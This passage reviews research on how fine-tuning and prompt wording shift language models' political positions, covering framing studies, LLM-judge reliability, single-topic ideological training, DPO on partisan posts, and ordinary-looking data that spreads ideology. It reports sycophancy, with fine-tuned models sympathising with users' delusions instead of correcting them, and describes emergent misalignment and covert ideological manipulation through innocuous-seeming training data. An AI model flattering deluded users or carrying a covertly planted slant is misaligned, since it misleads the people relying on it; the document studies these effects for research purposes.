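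The premise results are harder to interpret than the others. In multiple choice, the models rated two separately written statements, so the gap measures how readily they agree with each side's claims, and their view of the policy may not have changed. In free text, a model might discuss pressure on hospitals only because the user brought it up.

Changing the terms reversed the side that a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones, averaged over the two formats. The open-weight models reversed in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of free-text pairs, and the closed models in 7.3% and 1.2%. Most of the closed models' reversals came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which reversed in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9%. With only three closed models, this isn't good evidence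 that closed models in general reverse less often.

When a biography called the user liberal or conservative, every model that gave enough usable answers shifted in that direction. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.83 to 1.48 points for the open-weight models, 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left Gemini out of this analysis because it gave a usable answer to only 59% of the prompts, and it failed to answer more often when the biography suggested a conservative user.

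### Separating framing from rewording

Some of the reversals in POLI-SHIFT might have happened with any change of wording. None of its three treatments is a politically neutral paraphrase, so it can't show how many. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) include that control in *Framing Matters*, a study of decisions. They gave language models two-option choices from medicine, law, moral dilemmas and personal obligations, and framed each choice in different ways. For instance, they described a post containing "harmful ideology" either as unsafe for people or as a contested idea that raises an open debate.

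Framing changed 28.6% of decisions on average, but plain paraphrases also changed roughly 18% in the three small chat models at the centre of the study. The gap depended on the kind of frame. Narration that emphasised particular values changed 36–47% of decisions, compared with 18–22% for paraphrases. More vivid descriptions changed 9–17%, compared with 11–19% for paraphrases, so vividness had no visible effect beyond that of rewording.

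The first comparison also depends on whether the facts stayed the same. An automated evaluator rated the framed versions highly on this, but someone who thinks an ideology is harmful might say that calling it "a contested idea" omits the most important fact.

Random sensitivity to wording can't explain the average shifts in POLI-SHIFT, since these consistently went towards the side the terms suggested. But it could explain part of the 16.9%, so that figure shouldn't be read as the share of political opinions that one well-chosen word can overturn.

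### Why prompts have to be neutral or balanced

Prompt wording can affect a before-and-after comparison even when both models receive the same prompts, because fine-tuning may change how strongly a model responds to the wording. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite earlier work which found that training models to follow instructions made them more likely to agree with a user's stated politics.

Suppose that a model's score on a question is *a* + *kd*, where *a* is its position across balanced wordings, *d* is the slant of the question (+1 for one side and −1 for the other), and *k* is how far the slant moves it. The difference between the target and starting models is then

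$$(a_T-a_S)+(k_T-k_S)\,d.$$

Suppose both models have a position of 3.0 on the five-point scale, but the starting model has *k* = 0.2 and the target model has *k* = 0.6. Asked only about "illegal immigrants" (*d* = −1), they score 2.8 and 2.4, and the team concludes that fine-tuning moved the model 0.4 points against immigration. Asked only about "undocumented migrants", they score 3.2 and 3.6, and the team concludes the opposite. If the team averages the scores from both wordings, each model scores 3.0 and the false shift disappears. Half the difference between a model's two scores gives its *k*, which is also worth reporting because the model's users will choose their own words.

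A control model solves the problem only if its *k* matches the target's. A model trained on partisan articles may well have learned a stronger link between a side's vocabulary and its conclusions than one trained on neutral articles.

The other option is to ask a single neutral question, but *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* argues that political neutrality has no clear definition. POLI-SHIFT shows that the choice affects the result. Relative to the survey questions, the "pro" versions moved answers by 0.74 points and the "anti" versions by only 0.23, so the midpoint between the two was about 0.26 points away from the answer to the supposedly neutral question. The formula above is therefore only approximate, since a slant of the same size can have different effects in each direction. A careful study would use both kinds of prompt and report each result separately.

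Loaded words are only one source of variation. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) sampled 300 combinations of settings for the Political Compass Test and found that the language the prompt was written in significantly influenced the scores, as did the phrasing and answer format, which Röttger and colleagues had varied earlier. A stated ideology can also move an answer by more than a point, so a chat product's memory of earlier conversations should be switched off. Otherwise, the comparison may partly measure the experimenter's own politics.

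### Checking the judge

Most recent studies of free text use an LLM judge, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues report unusually detailed figures on how well this works. Their judges were Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout, which were also among the models they tested.

On the open-weight models' answers, the judges' scores had pairwise correlations of 0.70 to 0.79, and pairs of judges chose the same category (pro, neutral or anti) 70–78% of the time. On the closed models' answers, the correlations fell to 0.44 to 0.62, and agreement on the category to 40–58%. Members of the research team also scored 200 answers. Their consensus scores correlated at 0.85 with the median of the three judges' scores, and fell on the same side of the issue 80.5% of the time. But all 200 answers came from open-weight models, so the team did not check the closed models' answers, on which the judges disagreed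 most.

The choice of judge affects some findings more than others. Average effects hardly changed between judges, typically differing by 0.09 points, but the share of free-text reversals among the open-weight models ranged from 7.8% with one judge to 20.5% with another. Errors in both directions tend to cancel out in an average. A reversal rate is more sensitive because it depends on the judge scoring each answer correctly, and many answers lie close to the line between support and opposition.

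A judge may also be politically biased. When Kennedy and colleagues had models label news articles, Llama 3.1's labels tended to be to the right of those from AllSides. They interpret this as a left-wing bias, because more of the press looks right-wing from further left. Subtracting the control model's score from the target's removes a constant error, such as placing every text half a point too far right, but not an error that depends on the text. A judge that labels most texts "centre" will miss a shift from mildly to moderately conservative. If a judge rates blunt text as more conservative, its scores will show a political shift whenever fine-tuning makes a model more blunt.

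A team can test for this by having people score samples from the target and control models, then checking the judge's agreement with those scores separately for each model. Overall agreement can be good even when the judge is accurate on the control's ordinary prose but inaccurate on the target's. Using judges from several developers also helps, but they can share the same mistake. Kennedy and colleagues found that most of the commercial models largely agreed with one another but matched AllSides on fewer than half of the articles.

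Some measures need no judge. Rozado compared AI-generated language with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress, and combined this measure with three others into an index. Patel and Pavlick's perplexity test can detect differences between two sets of outputs without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. These methods have their own biases. Li and colleagues note that their embedding models were trained mostly on web prose and may therefore exaggerate the distance to literary writing.

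Like the Middlebury researchers' word statistics, judge-free measures detect vocabulary better than argument. A model that starts to write "illegal immigrants" will score closer to Republicans on a measure of shared language, even if it argues for giving those immigrants citizenship.

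## Training on one topic and on preference pairs: the 2024 experiments

The magazines and books Rozado used as training data covered most political subjects, so they probably included each side's view on much of what the tests covered. Two studies from 2024 used more controlled data. In one, researchers trained chat models on a single topic, such as race, and checked whether the models' answers on other topics also shifted. In the other, researchers turned partisan social media posts into pairs of opposing answers and compared training on those pairs with training on the posts themselves.

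### Opposite answers to the same question

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran the single-topic experiment in *How Susceptible Are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* Their dataset, IdeoINST, has about 6,000 questions, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reused it in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*. They report that Chen and colleagues built it by expanding OpinionQA, a collection of opinion-survey questions adapted for language models, to cover six topics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science.

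One question is whether the criminal justice system treats Black people less fairly than white people, white people less fairly than Black people, or both about equally. The left-leaning answer picks the first option and attributes disparities in arrests, sentencing and the use of force to systemic bias. The right-leaning answer doesn't pick any option. It says unfair treatment may happen, but warns against generalising and recommends judging each case on the evidence.

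These answers differ in frame as well as stance. The left-leaning answers blame an institution and propose addressing its inequalities, while the right-leaning answers see only individual cases and so no institutional problem to explain. A model trained on the right-leaning answers may therefore learn to avoid choosing among a survey's options as well as to favour conservative ones.

To score a model, a judge reads its answers and labels each one left-leaning or right-leaning. With *L* left-leaning and *R* right-leaning answers, the score is

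$$S=\frac{R-L}{R+L}.$$

If 70 answers out of 100 lean left and 30 lean right, *S* is −0.4. Zhang and colleagues followed this procedure with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge could not label an answer neutral, so a model that always argued both sides could score almost anywhere on the scale.

The models leaned left before fine-tuning. *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?* by Blumenthal reports this for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. The article comes from the institute where Chen's co-author Kristina Lerman works. Zhang and colleagues found the same lean on almost every topic in four later models, though Llama 3.2 3B leaned slightly right on crime.

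According to Blumenthal, as few as 100 examples changed a model's behaviour, and GPT-3.5 was easier to change than Llama 2. A hundred examples is about a tenth of what IdeoINST has for each topic, and close to the 80 in PALMS. GPT-3.5 may have been easier to change because it was more capable, which would fit the PALMS finding that larger models changed more. But people could fine-tune GPT-3.5 only through OpenAI's service, so the training procedures probably differed, and that could also explain the difference.

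Lerman is concerned about misuse, and suggests that parties and activists could use such models to spread their beliefs or influence elections, and that companies could use them to turn the public against regulation. The experiment shows that the training is cheap, but it didn't test whether the resulting text persuades anyone.

### Movement on the other topics

More surprisingly, Chen and colleagues found that training a model on one topic changed its answers on others. For example, a model trained on right-leaning answers about race also gave more right-leaning answers about the economy.

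Zhang and colleagues repeated this with Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, and tried to find where in the network it happens. They looked at neurons, units that each produce a number, called an activation, for every token. For each topic, they trained one copy of a model on the left answers and another on the right answers, ran both copies on the same text, and picked out the neurons whose activations differed most. They called a neuron "general" if it was picked for all six topics and "topic-specific" if it wasn't.

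General neurons made up about 4.35% of the total and topic-specific ones about 0.65%, so most neurons on each topic's list were also on every other topic's list. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the right-leaning training with the general neurons frozen, so training could not change their weights. As a control, they also froze randomly chosen neurons.

The table gives their spillover results for Llama 3.1 8B, measured as root-mean-square error. A larger number means more movement on topics outside the training data.

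| Topic of the training data | Nothing frozen | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 |

Crime spilled over most, and gender and race least. Zhang and colleagues report that freezing the general neurons reduced spillover by 20.6% on average for this model. In their table, the average falls from 0.63 to 0.42, a relative drop of about a third, which leaves most of the spillover in place. They seem to have reported the 0.21-point drop as a percentage.

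The test prompt also has a problem. As printed, it requests an answer of fewer than 100 words that reflects "a leaning perspective", without naming a side or asking for the model's opinion. An untouched chat model usually gives a left-leaning answer. A model fine-tuned on a thousand right-leaning answers may treat the same words as a request for another of those. Its score would then move on every topic, even if its answers to an ordinary user's questions had hardly changed. Asking the questions without requesting a slant would show how much of the spillover remains.

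The "general political neurons" may also be less political than their name suggests. In the criminal justice example, the left answer is assertive and the right answer hedges. If that is typical of IdeoINST, neurons that control hedging would differ between the left and right copies on all six topics. To help rule this out, one could train one copy on assertive answers about cookery and another on hedged ones, then check whether the same neurons differ.

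### A coherent ideology or opinions that go together

If training a model on opinions about race also shifts its answers on economics, the cause could be patterns in the pretraining text. Writers who oppose affirmative action are more likely than average to oppose higher taxes, and the pretraining text includes many of them. Training a model to oppose affirmative action would then make it more likely to write like these people on tax too, even without a principle that connects the two. So the shift alone doesn't show that the model has acquired a right-wing ideology and is applying it.

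The two explanations predict different results when a principle conflicts with a party's position. Someone who applied free-market principles consistently would probably let employers hire workers from abroad, but many American conservatives support both free markets and strict limits on immigration. Researchers could train a model only on arguments for free markets and then ask it about work visas. More permissive answers after training would suggest that the model was applying the principle, while more restrictive answers would more likely mean that it was reproducing a set of opinions conservatives often hold together. Invented disputes, on which no party has a position, would be another good test.

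Neither study ran a test like this, but some of the evidence favours the bundle. Graham and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 on economics alone changed its answers on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Free-market economics doesn't imply any particular taste in music or food, but people who support it may well share some tastes.

Weak associations may not be enough to shift a model's political views, however. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to support coastal teams and another to support southern ones. They expected the first to become liberal and the second conservative, but found no clear shift in either direction on nine political questions.

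Some of the spillover between IdeoINST's topics probably occurs because the topics overlap. The crime set includes the question about whether the justice system treats Black people fairly, so training a model on crime also trains it on race. This may help explain why crime had the largest spillover. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a slight overlap between topics. Removing every training question that mentions a test topic would give a cleaner measure of spillover.

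### From posts to pairs

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) focused more on how to instil an ideology efficiently than on how far it spreads. They took right-leaning posts from Truth Social, whose audience is mostly conservative, and left-leaning posts from Reddit forums that an existing dataset classed as Democratic. They then prepared the data using Llama 3 70B, a larger model than the ones they planned to train.

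1. Llama rated each post from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that the post had no political content, 1 that it expressed the other side's politics, 2 that it could express the target ideology, and 3 that it did so strongly.
2. Llama wrote an instruction that the post could answer. A post complaining about the president, for example, might get the instruction "Give your opinion of the president's record." The post itself became the answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples.
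3. For the preference data, Llama wrote two new answers to each instruction, one for the target ideology and one for the opposing party. Its prompt asked for the opposing answer to match the original in length and points of argument. There were 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning sets of this kind.

(The printed prompt for the favoured right-leaning answers asks for Democratic views. This must be a copying error, since the published samples are right-leaning.)

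Agiza and colleagues gave several reasons for training on preference pairs instead of raw posts. Training on the posts without instructions moved a model inefficiently on the Political Compass. Adding instructions worked better, but the answers were still social media posts, with unstructured arguments and inconsistent styles, and the trained model copied these faults. Answers written by Llama were tidier. The researchers also thought that showing the model an opposing answer would help it learn what to avoid.

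The drawback is that the posts serve only as starting material. A model trained on the pairs learns Llama 3 70B's version of how a Republican or Democrat would answer, which may differ from what people write on Truth Social or Reddit.

### The preference-tuning formula

Agiza and colleagues trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Earlier forms of preference tuning first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to pursue the same objective without either step, by training directly on the pairs. As written out in *BiasGuard* (2025), the loss for one pair is

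$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Here *x* is the instruction, *y_w* the preferred answer ("w" for winning) and *y_l* the rejected one ("l" for losing). The model being trained assigns an answer the probability π_θ, and a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the starting model, assigns it π_ref. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) turns the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1.

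A smaller value of the constant β lets the model drift further from the reference. For the expression in brackets to reach 1, the two log ratios must differ by 10 if β is 0.1, but only by 2 if β is 0.5. Agiza and colleagues used 0.1.

In one of their right-leaning pairs, the instruction is to analyse the impact of President Biden's policies on the American economy and society. Both answers begin identically, through the phrase "reveals a multitude of". The preferred answer continues with "devastating consequences" that have harmed millions of Americans, and the rejected one with "positive consequences" that have improved millions of lives.

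At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose that the starting model gave "devastating" a probability of 0.02 at that point in the sentence and "positive" 0.20, and that training swaps the two figures (all invented). The preferred answer is now ten times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely, if nothing else has changed. The loss is then

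$$-\log\sigma(0.1\times 2.30+0.1\times 2.30)=-\log\sigma(0.46)\approx 0.49.$$

The shared opening doesn't affect the DPO loss because its words have the same probabilities in both answers, so their contributions cancel. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer, by contrast, would also have trained the model to produce the opening. With a closely matched pair, DPO mainly trains the model on the words that distinguish a Republican answer from a Democratic one.

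DPO rewards only the gap in likelihood between the two answers, so the loss can fall even if the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further. DPO also trains the model on any non-political differences between the answers. In another pair, the instruction is to explain how to ensure that sources on geopolitical history are credible. The preferred answer relies on primary documents, think tanks that share the speaker's values, Fox News and Breitbart. The rejected answer recommends cross-checking news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking sites. Training on this pair could make the model both more conservative and less inclined to check its facts. Agiza and colleagues didn't test factual accuracy.

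### What changed in the answers

Agiza and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using LoRA on a single graphics card. At intervals during training, they gave the models the Political Compass Test and five prompts about politics, and had GPT-4 score the replies to the prompts from 0 (very left-leaning) to 20 (very right-leaning). The models moved in the political direction of their training data, whether the data were posts with instructions or preference pairs. Agiza and colleagues plot the models' positions on the economic and social axes without giving coordinates, so readers can see the direction of each shift but not its exact size.

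The neutral-training effect that Kamal and colleagues found can't account for these opposite shifts. The GPT-4 scores are limited evidence because two of the five prompts are identical, and all five are direct questions about the model's ideology, a party or a politician. The scores can detect a change in the model's stated opinions or in the character it presents, but they can't show whether it would frame a news story differently.

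The sample answers are more useful for that. The table summarises three replies from Llama 3 8B after each kind of training. The answers given after training on preference pairs seem to come from the left-leaning version of the model.

| Statement | After training on posts | After training on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment | Strongly agrees, because unemployment is a sign of a bad economy | Strongly agrees, because it protects purchasing power and helps people left behind by stagnant wages |
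| Protectionism is sometimes necessary in trade | Agrees, and repeats the point | Prefers international cooperation, education and training, as fairer to workers and the public |
| The death penalty should be an option for the most serious crimes | Disagrees, with no reason | Strongly disagrees, citing racial and economic disparities, wrongful convictions and a failure to deter crime |

After training on the posts, the model stated positions briefly, in lower case, and sometimes with reasons that make no sense. For example, concern about unemployment is a reason to *reject* the first statement. After training on the preference pairs, the model gave reasons that also framed the issue. Its answer on the death penalty now presents the problem as an unequal justice system.

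On inflation, the pair-trained model strongly agrees with a position more often associated with the economic right, but it defends that position with an egalitarian argument, a frame that a questionnaire would not capture.

Training on posts also affected the character the model presented. When asked for its ideology, the right-leaning Mistral answered as a conservative who believed in the free market, the traditional family and the Second Amendment. It described public education as "a joke" that indoctrinates children. The left-leaning Mistral described public education as a fundamental right, but it also described itself as a libertarian and ended with a stray "can't afford it". In contrast, both answers in the IdeoINST example are polite, impersonal paragraphs. Training on data like that would change the frame and the stance with much less effect on tone.

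It isn't clear how much of PoliTune's improvement came from using pairs. The pair-trained models also learned from Llama's prose instead of social media posts, saw fewer examples, and used a different loss, any of which could explain their tidier answers. Agiza and colleagues describe an intermediate method, supervised fine-tuning on Llama's answers alone, but report no separate results for it. If that version had written as well as the pair-trained models, the benefit would have come from the cleaner text, not the opposing answers.

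The models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024. Their finding that the effects of training on one topic spread to others is the best supported on later models, by Zhang and colleagues' results on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 and Graham and colleagues' on GPT-4.1. Graham and colleagues used 200 questions, which also fits the claim that a small dataset is enough but doesn't establish 100 as a threshold. None of these later experiments compared preference pairs with raw posts, so the finding on that comparison still rests on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

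## Ordinary-looking data that shifts a model's politics

Most of the experiments so far used openly political training data. Anyone reading Chen and colleagues' answers about race could see which side they favoured, even if the effect on other topics was unexpected. Graham and colleagues asked whether data that looks harmless, such as economics lessons or advice for managers, could also change a model's politics. They call this ideological generalisation, meaning a shift in ideological position on topics the fine-tuning data didn't cover. They found it with nearly every dataset they tried, though their control models suggest some of the shift comes from the tone of the training data rather than its politics.

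### Emergent misalignment

The closest precedent is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities that the requests hadn't asked for, and the models then gave toxic answers to ordinary questions. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear when the requests gave a harmless educational reason for wanting insecure code, so the vulnerable code can't have been the whole cause. Writing such code for a computer security class is helpful, whereas putting it in an unsuspecting user's program seems malicious.

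Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, got a similar effect without any harmful training data. After fine-tuning on statements of unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other areas, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9% of the questions from the original study. Woodruff compared this with training on popular tastes and concluded that the misalignment came from the preferences being unpopular.

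### The training data

Graham and colleagues built small sets of questions and had a stronger language model write the answers, usually in several versions.

| Subject | Questions | Versions of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 200 | Right-leaning, left-leaning, balanced |
| Business and finance | 62 | Right-leaning, left-leaning, balanced |
| Musical taste | 100 | A conservative country fan; a progressive fan of pop, indie and hip-hop |
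| Judging music | 150 | A classical-music snob; someone open to all music |
| Food safety | 100 | Accurate; accurate in the tone of a wellness magazine; pseudoscientific |
| Workplace problems | 50 | Advice focused on diversity and inclusion |
| Food supplements | 50 | Sales copy with research behind every claim |

Only the pseudoscientific food answers are factually wrong. The others are defensible and would pass an automated moderation filter, but they aren't neutral. One economics question is about what determines the best tax base. According to the right-leaning answer, taxes on capital and profits are especially damaging to investment, and rates should be low on a narrow base. According to the left-leaning answer, capital income is concentrated among the rich and should be taxed, with better enforcement of the rules. Both cite "the evidence" in dry academic prose. They differ mainly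 in whether they frame the problem as distortion or inequality.

The workplace answers consistently attribute problems to the organisation rather than to individuals. If women leave a company at higher rates than men, for example, the answer describes the problem as systemic and suggests checking for unequal promotion, feedback and treatment of carers. A reader would probably notice the slant, but a company might still use answers like these to train a human-resources assistant.

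Graham and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each version for four passes, with one example per step, so each economics model received 800 small updates. They also rewrote the economics answers in the usual ChatGPT tone, keeping the content the same, and trained more copies on those.

### How far the shift spread

An unmodified GPT-4.1 judged the lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift on each prompt is the difference between the two models' averages,

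$$\Delta=\bar{s}_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\bar{s}_{\text{starting}},$$

where *s̄* is the average score over repeated answers. A negative number means a shift to the right. Graham and colleagues then average the shifts over all the prompts in a category, such as criminal justice. What they call *breadth* is the range of categories outside the training topic where this average differs significantly from zero.

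These are the results for the academic versions of the economics models in some of the categories:

| Questions about | Right-leaning | Left-leaning | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (not used in training) | −0.23 | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
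| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

All three models shifted significantly in all ten ideological categories outside economics. Graham and colleagues report average shifts of +0.17 for the left-leaning model and −0.19 for the right-leaning one, though the detailed results used for the table average +0.19 and −0.20. These shifts were nearly as large as those on economics, and the right-leaning model shifted more on criminal justice than on the subject it was trained on.

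The business models shifted by +0.13 and −0.14, although their training data covered topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts. The workplace model, trained on 50 pieces of advice on personnel problems, shifted by +0.15. That is about 90% of the shift in the left-leaning economics model, which was trained on 200 answers on economic policy, or 77% if we use the detailed average.

As a negative control, the researchers used 46 prompts about hobbies, games and practical skills, and the economics models' scores hardly changed. This shows that the judge wasn't marking every answer from a fine-tuned model as political. But an answer about jigsaw puzzles contains little that a judge could score as left or right, so these prompts can't detect a general change in how a model answers political questions.

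The balanced model is a better control for that. Its average shift was −0.05, and subtracting this gives shifts of about −0.15 for the right-leaning model and +0.25 for the left-leaning one. After this adjustment, the left-leaning answers had a clearly larger effect, whereas the unadjusted shifts were about equal in size.

### Other measures and another model

Scores from an LLM judge may reflect the judge's own politics, so Graham and colleagues also used two measures that don't involve a judge. In the first, the models chose between a left-coded and a right-coded option on 159 questions. The right-leaning economics model chose the left-coded option 23% of the time, the balanced model 60% and the left-leaning model 84%.

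The second was OpinionQA, the collection of survey questions from which Chen and colleagues built their dataset. The score is the similarity of a model's answers to Democrats' answers, minus their similarity to Republicans'. It was +0.047 for GPT-4.1, +0.008 for the right-leaning economics model and +0.072 for the left-leaning one. Both changes are small. Right-leaning training made the answers more similar to Republicans' (from 0.662 to 0.703) but no less similar to Democrats'. Left-leaning training made them slightly less similar to both parties', and the score rose only because the drop was larger for Republicans.

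The effect was weaker in Gemma-3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and whether right-leaning answers pushed it further right than balanced ones depended on the measure. On the LLM judge's scores, where negative is rightward, right-leaning economics answers shifted the model by −0.04, balanced answers by −0.06 and left-leaning economics answers by +0.09. On the forced-choice questions, the right-leaning model made left-coded choices 21% of the time, the balanced model 32% and the left-leaning model 46%, compared with 39% before training.

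Gemma's smaller shifts may reflect less training rather than greater resistance. Its economics training used batches of 16 examples, so it made about 100 updates, compared with GPT-4.1's 800. Training for less time, or training fewer parameters with LoRA, produced even smaller shifts.

### Fine-tuning compared with examples in the prompt

GPT-4.1 may already associate free-market economics with conservative views on crime. If so, a few examples in the prompt might be enough to bring those views out. Graham and colleagues tested this with a few-shot baseline. They put five of the 200 questions and answers into the prompt, and told the unmodified model to continue with the same style, perspective and values "across all topics". They repeated this with five random selections of examples. *Amplification* is the fine-tuned model's average shift in a category minus the few-shot baseline's:

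$$A=\bar{\Delta}_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\bar{\Delta}_{\text{few-shot}}.$$

On economics, the prompt reproduced most of the shift from fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples moved the model by −0.21, compared with −0.26 for fine-tuning, and left-leaning examples moved it by +0.17, compared with +0.24. (These figures come from a different evaluation run from those in the table.) On the other ten topics, right-leaning examples moved the model by only about −0.01 on average, compared with −0.21 for fine-tuning, and on criminal justice they moved it slightly to the left. But left-leaning examples still moved it by +0.15, compared with +0.21 for fine-tuning.

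Graham and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies the shift in both the left-leaning and right-leaning models. For the left-leaning model the amplification is small, and on criminal justice, moral questions and personal relationships it is indistinguishable from zero. The starting model probably gives left-leaning answers readily, but its earlier training may keep it from extending right-leaning economics to other subjects unless further training changes its weights.

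The comparison also gives fine-tuning 40 times as many examples as prompting. An entire economics dataset is about 46,000 tokens by the paper's counts, so it would fit in GPT-4.1's prompt. A prompting baseline with all 200 examples would show how much of the gap comes from changing the weights and how much from seeing more data.

Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a way to preview the effects of fine-tuning with little compute, but it seems least reliable for the datasets that developers would most want warning about. It worked for the left-leaning economics data but would have given almost no warning about the right-leaning data. For the classical-music snob's answers, it predicted a leftward shift, but the fine-tuned model moved slightly right on average. Few-shot examples of insecure code also failed to reproduce emergent misalignment.

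### Extreme answers

Some of the fine-tuned models went far beyond ordinary partisan opinion. The right-leaning economics model claimed that differences in achievement between racial groups are largely inherited, and the left-leaning one argued that real redistribution usually takes violence or the threat of it. To measure this, Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts on hard-right themes and 85 on hard-left ones. A judge scored how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.09 on the hard-right prompts and 0.11 on the hard-left ones. These are the scores of the economics models, in both tones:

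| Training answers | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning, academic | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced, academic | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning, academic | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-leaning, ChatGPT tone | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Balanced, ChatGPT tone | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Left-leaning, ChatGPT tone | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Among the models trained on academic prose, the right-leaning one was slightly more extreme on hard-left prompts than on hard-right ones, and the balanced one was just as extreme as the right-leaning one on hard-right prompts. The models trained in the ChatGPT tone, however, were each more extreme on prompts from their own side. Academic prose therefore seems to have made the models more likely to argue for extreme positions on either side, in addition to any effect of the slant.

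Many of these prompts ask for an argument for an extreme view or present one as common ground, so a high score can mean just that the model went along with the user. Graham and colleagues therefore also asked eight open questions, such as what the model thinks about immigrants, 20 times each. The judge labelled 28% of the right-leaning academic model's answers as extreme, and 51% of those from the model trained to be a conservative country fan. It labelled none from the starting model or the balanced economics models as extreme. Because there were only eight questions, the 95% interval for the 28% figure is wide, from 7% to 48%.

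The right-leaning model trained in the ChatGPT tone gave extreme answers to these questions only 2% of the time. Neither the slant nor the academic tone had much effect on its own here, but training with both produced a model that made racist claims unprompted. The training answers contained no offensive content for a developer to find.

### Balanced economics and academic prose

The first section left open whether the balanced model moved right because of its economics, as Graham and colleagues believe, or because of its dry academic prose. The ChatGPT-tone version helps separate these explanations because it learned from the same balanced content. Its average shift was smaller in size than −0.02, compared with −0.05 for the academic version, and was significant in only three of the ten categories. The pattern was the same on OpinionQA, where the academic version scored +0.034 and the ChatGPT-tone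 version scored +0.046, almost identical to the starting model's +0.047.

Most of the rightward shift therefore seems to come from the tone. But the researchers trained each model only once, and their confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between training runs, so a difference of 0.03 or 0.04 may not be repeatable.

On economics questions outside the training set, GPT-4.1 scored 0.54 and the balanced model scored 0.50, the midpoint of the judge's scale, so the shift to the right didn't make the balanced model right-wing by that measure. Whether the shift added a bias or removed one depends on where you think the midpoint should be.

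### Accurate advice in a wellness-magazine voice

Tone had a larger effect in the food-safety experiment. One model was trained on plainly scientific answers and another on answers with the same basic content in the voice of "a polished wellness publication". In one example, the scientific answer explains bacterial growth with equations and pathogen names. The wellness answer gives the same temperature limits but talks about keeping food "wholesome" and describes in the first person what the writer does after shopping. This changes the character the model presents as well as the tone.

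A judge then scored answers on other subjects from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous, in the style of wellness culture). After training on the wellness answers, scores rose by 0.49 on health, 0.55 on architecture and 0.35 on history. Graham and colleagues take this as evidence that training on accurate answers written in a pseudoscientific tone can make a model more credulous in general.

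These scores overstate the change in belief because the scale counts both wellness language and false claims. The score on the hobby prompts, which served as the negative control for economics, rose by 0.27. Answers about board games leave little room for pseudoscience, so much of that increase must come from wellness language.

Forty prompts from users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as giving up insulin, give better evidence about belief. The judge scored how firmly each answer challenged the user, from 0 to 1. The starting model scored 0.74, the model trained on scientific answers 0.82, the one trained on wellness answers 0.58, and the one trained on openly pseudoscientific answers 0.10. When a user blamed a phone mast for intrusive thoughts, the starting model corrected the mistake, while the wellness model offered sympathy.

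But the right-leaning model trained on business advice about pricing and investment scored even lower, at 0.51. The supplement-sales model scored 0.59. The common feature of these datasets may be a confident adviser who helps people do what they want, and that might be enough to make a model less willing to contradict a user.

### Other experiments with style and taste

Independent evidence suggests that style carries political information. *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs* cites research showing that conservatives use more noun-based constructions and that people's non-political social media posts reveal their ideology. A model trained on such text could learn the association between style and ideology without seeing any political statements.

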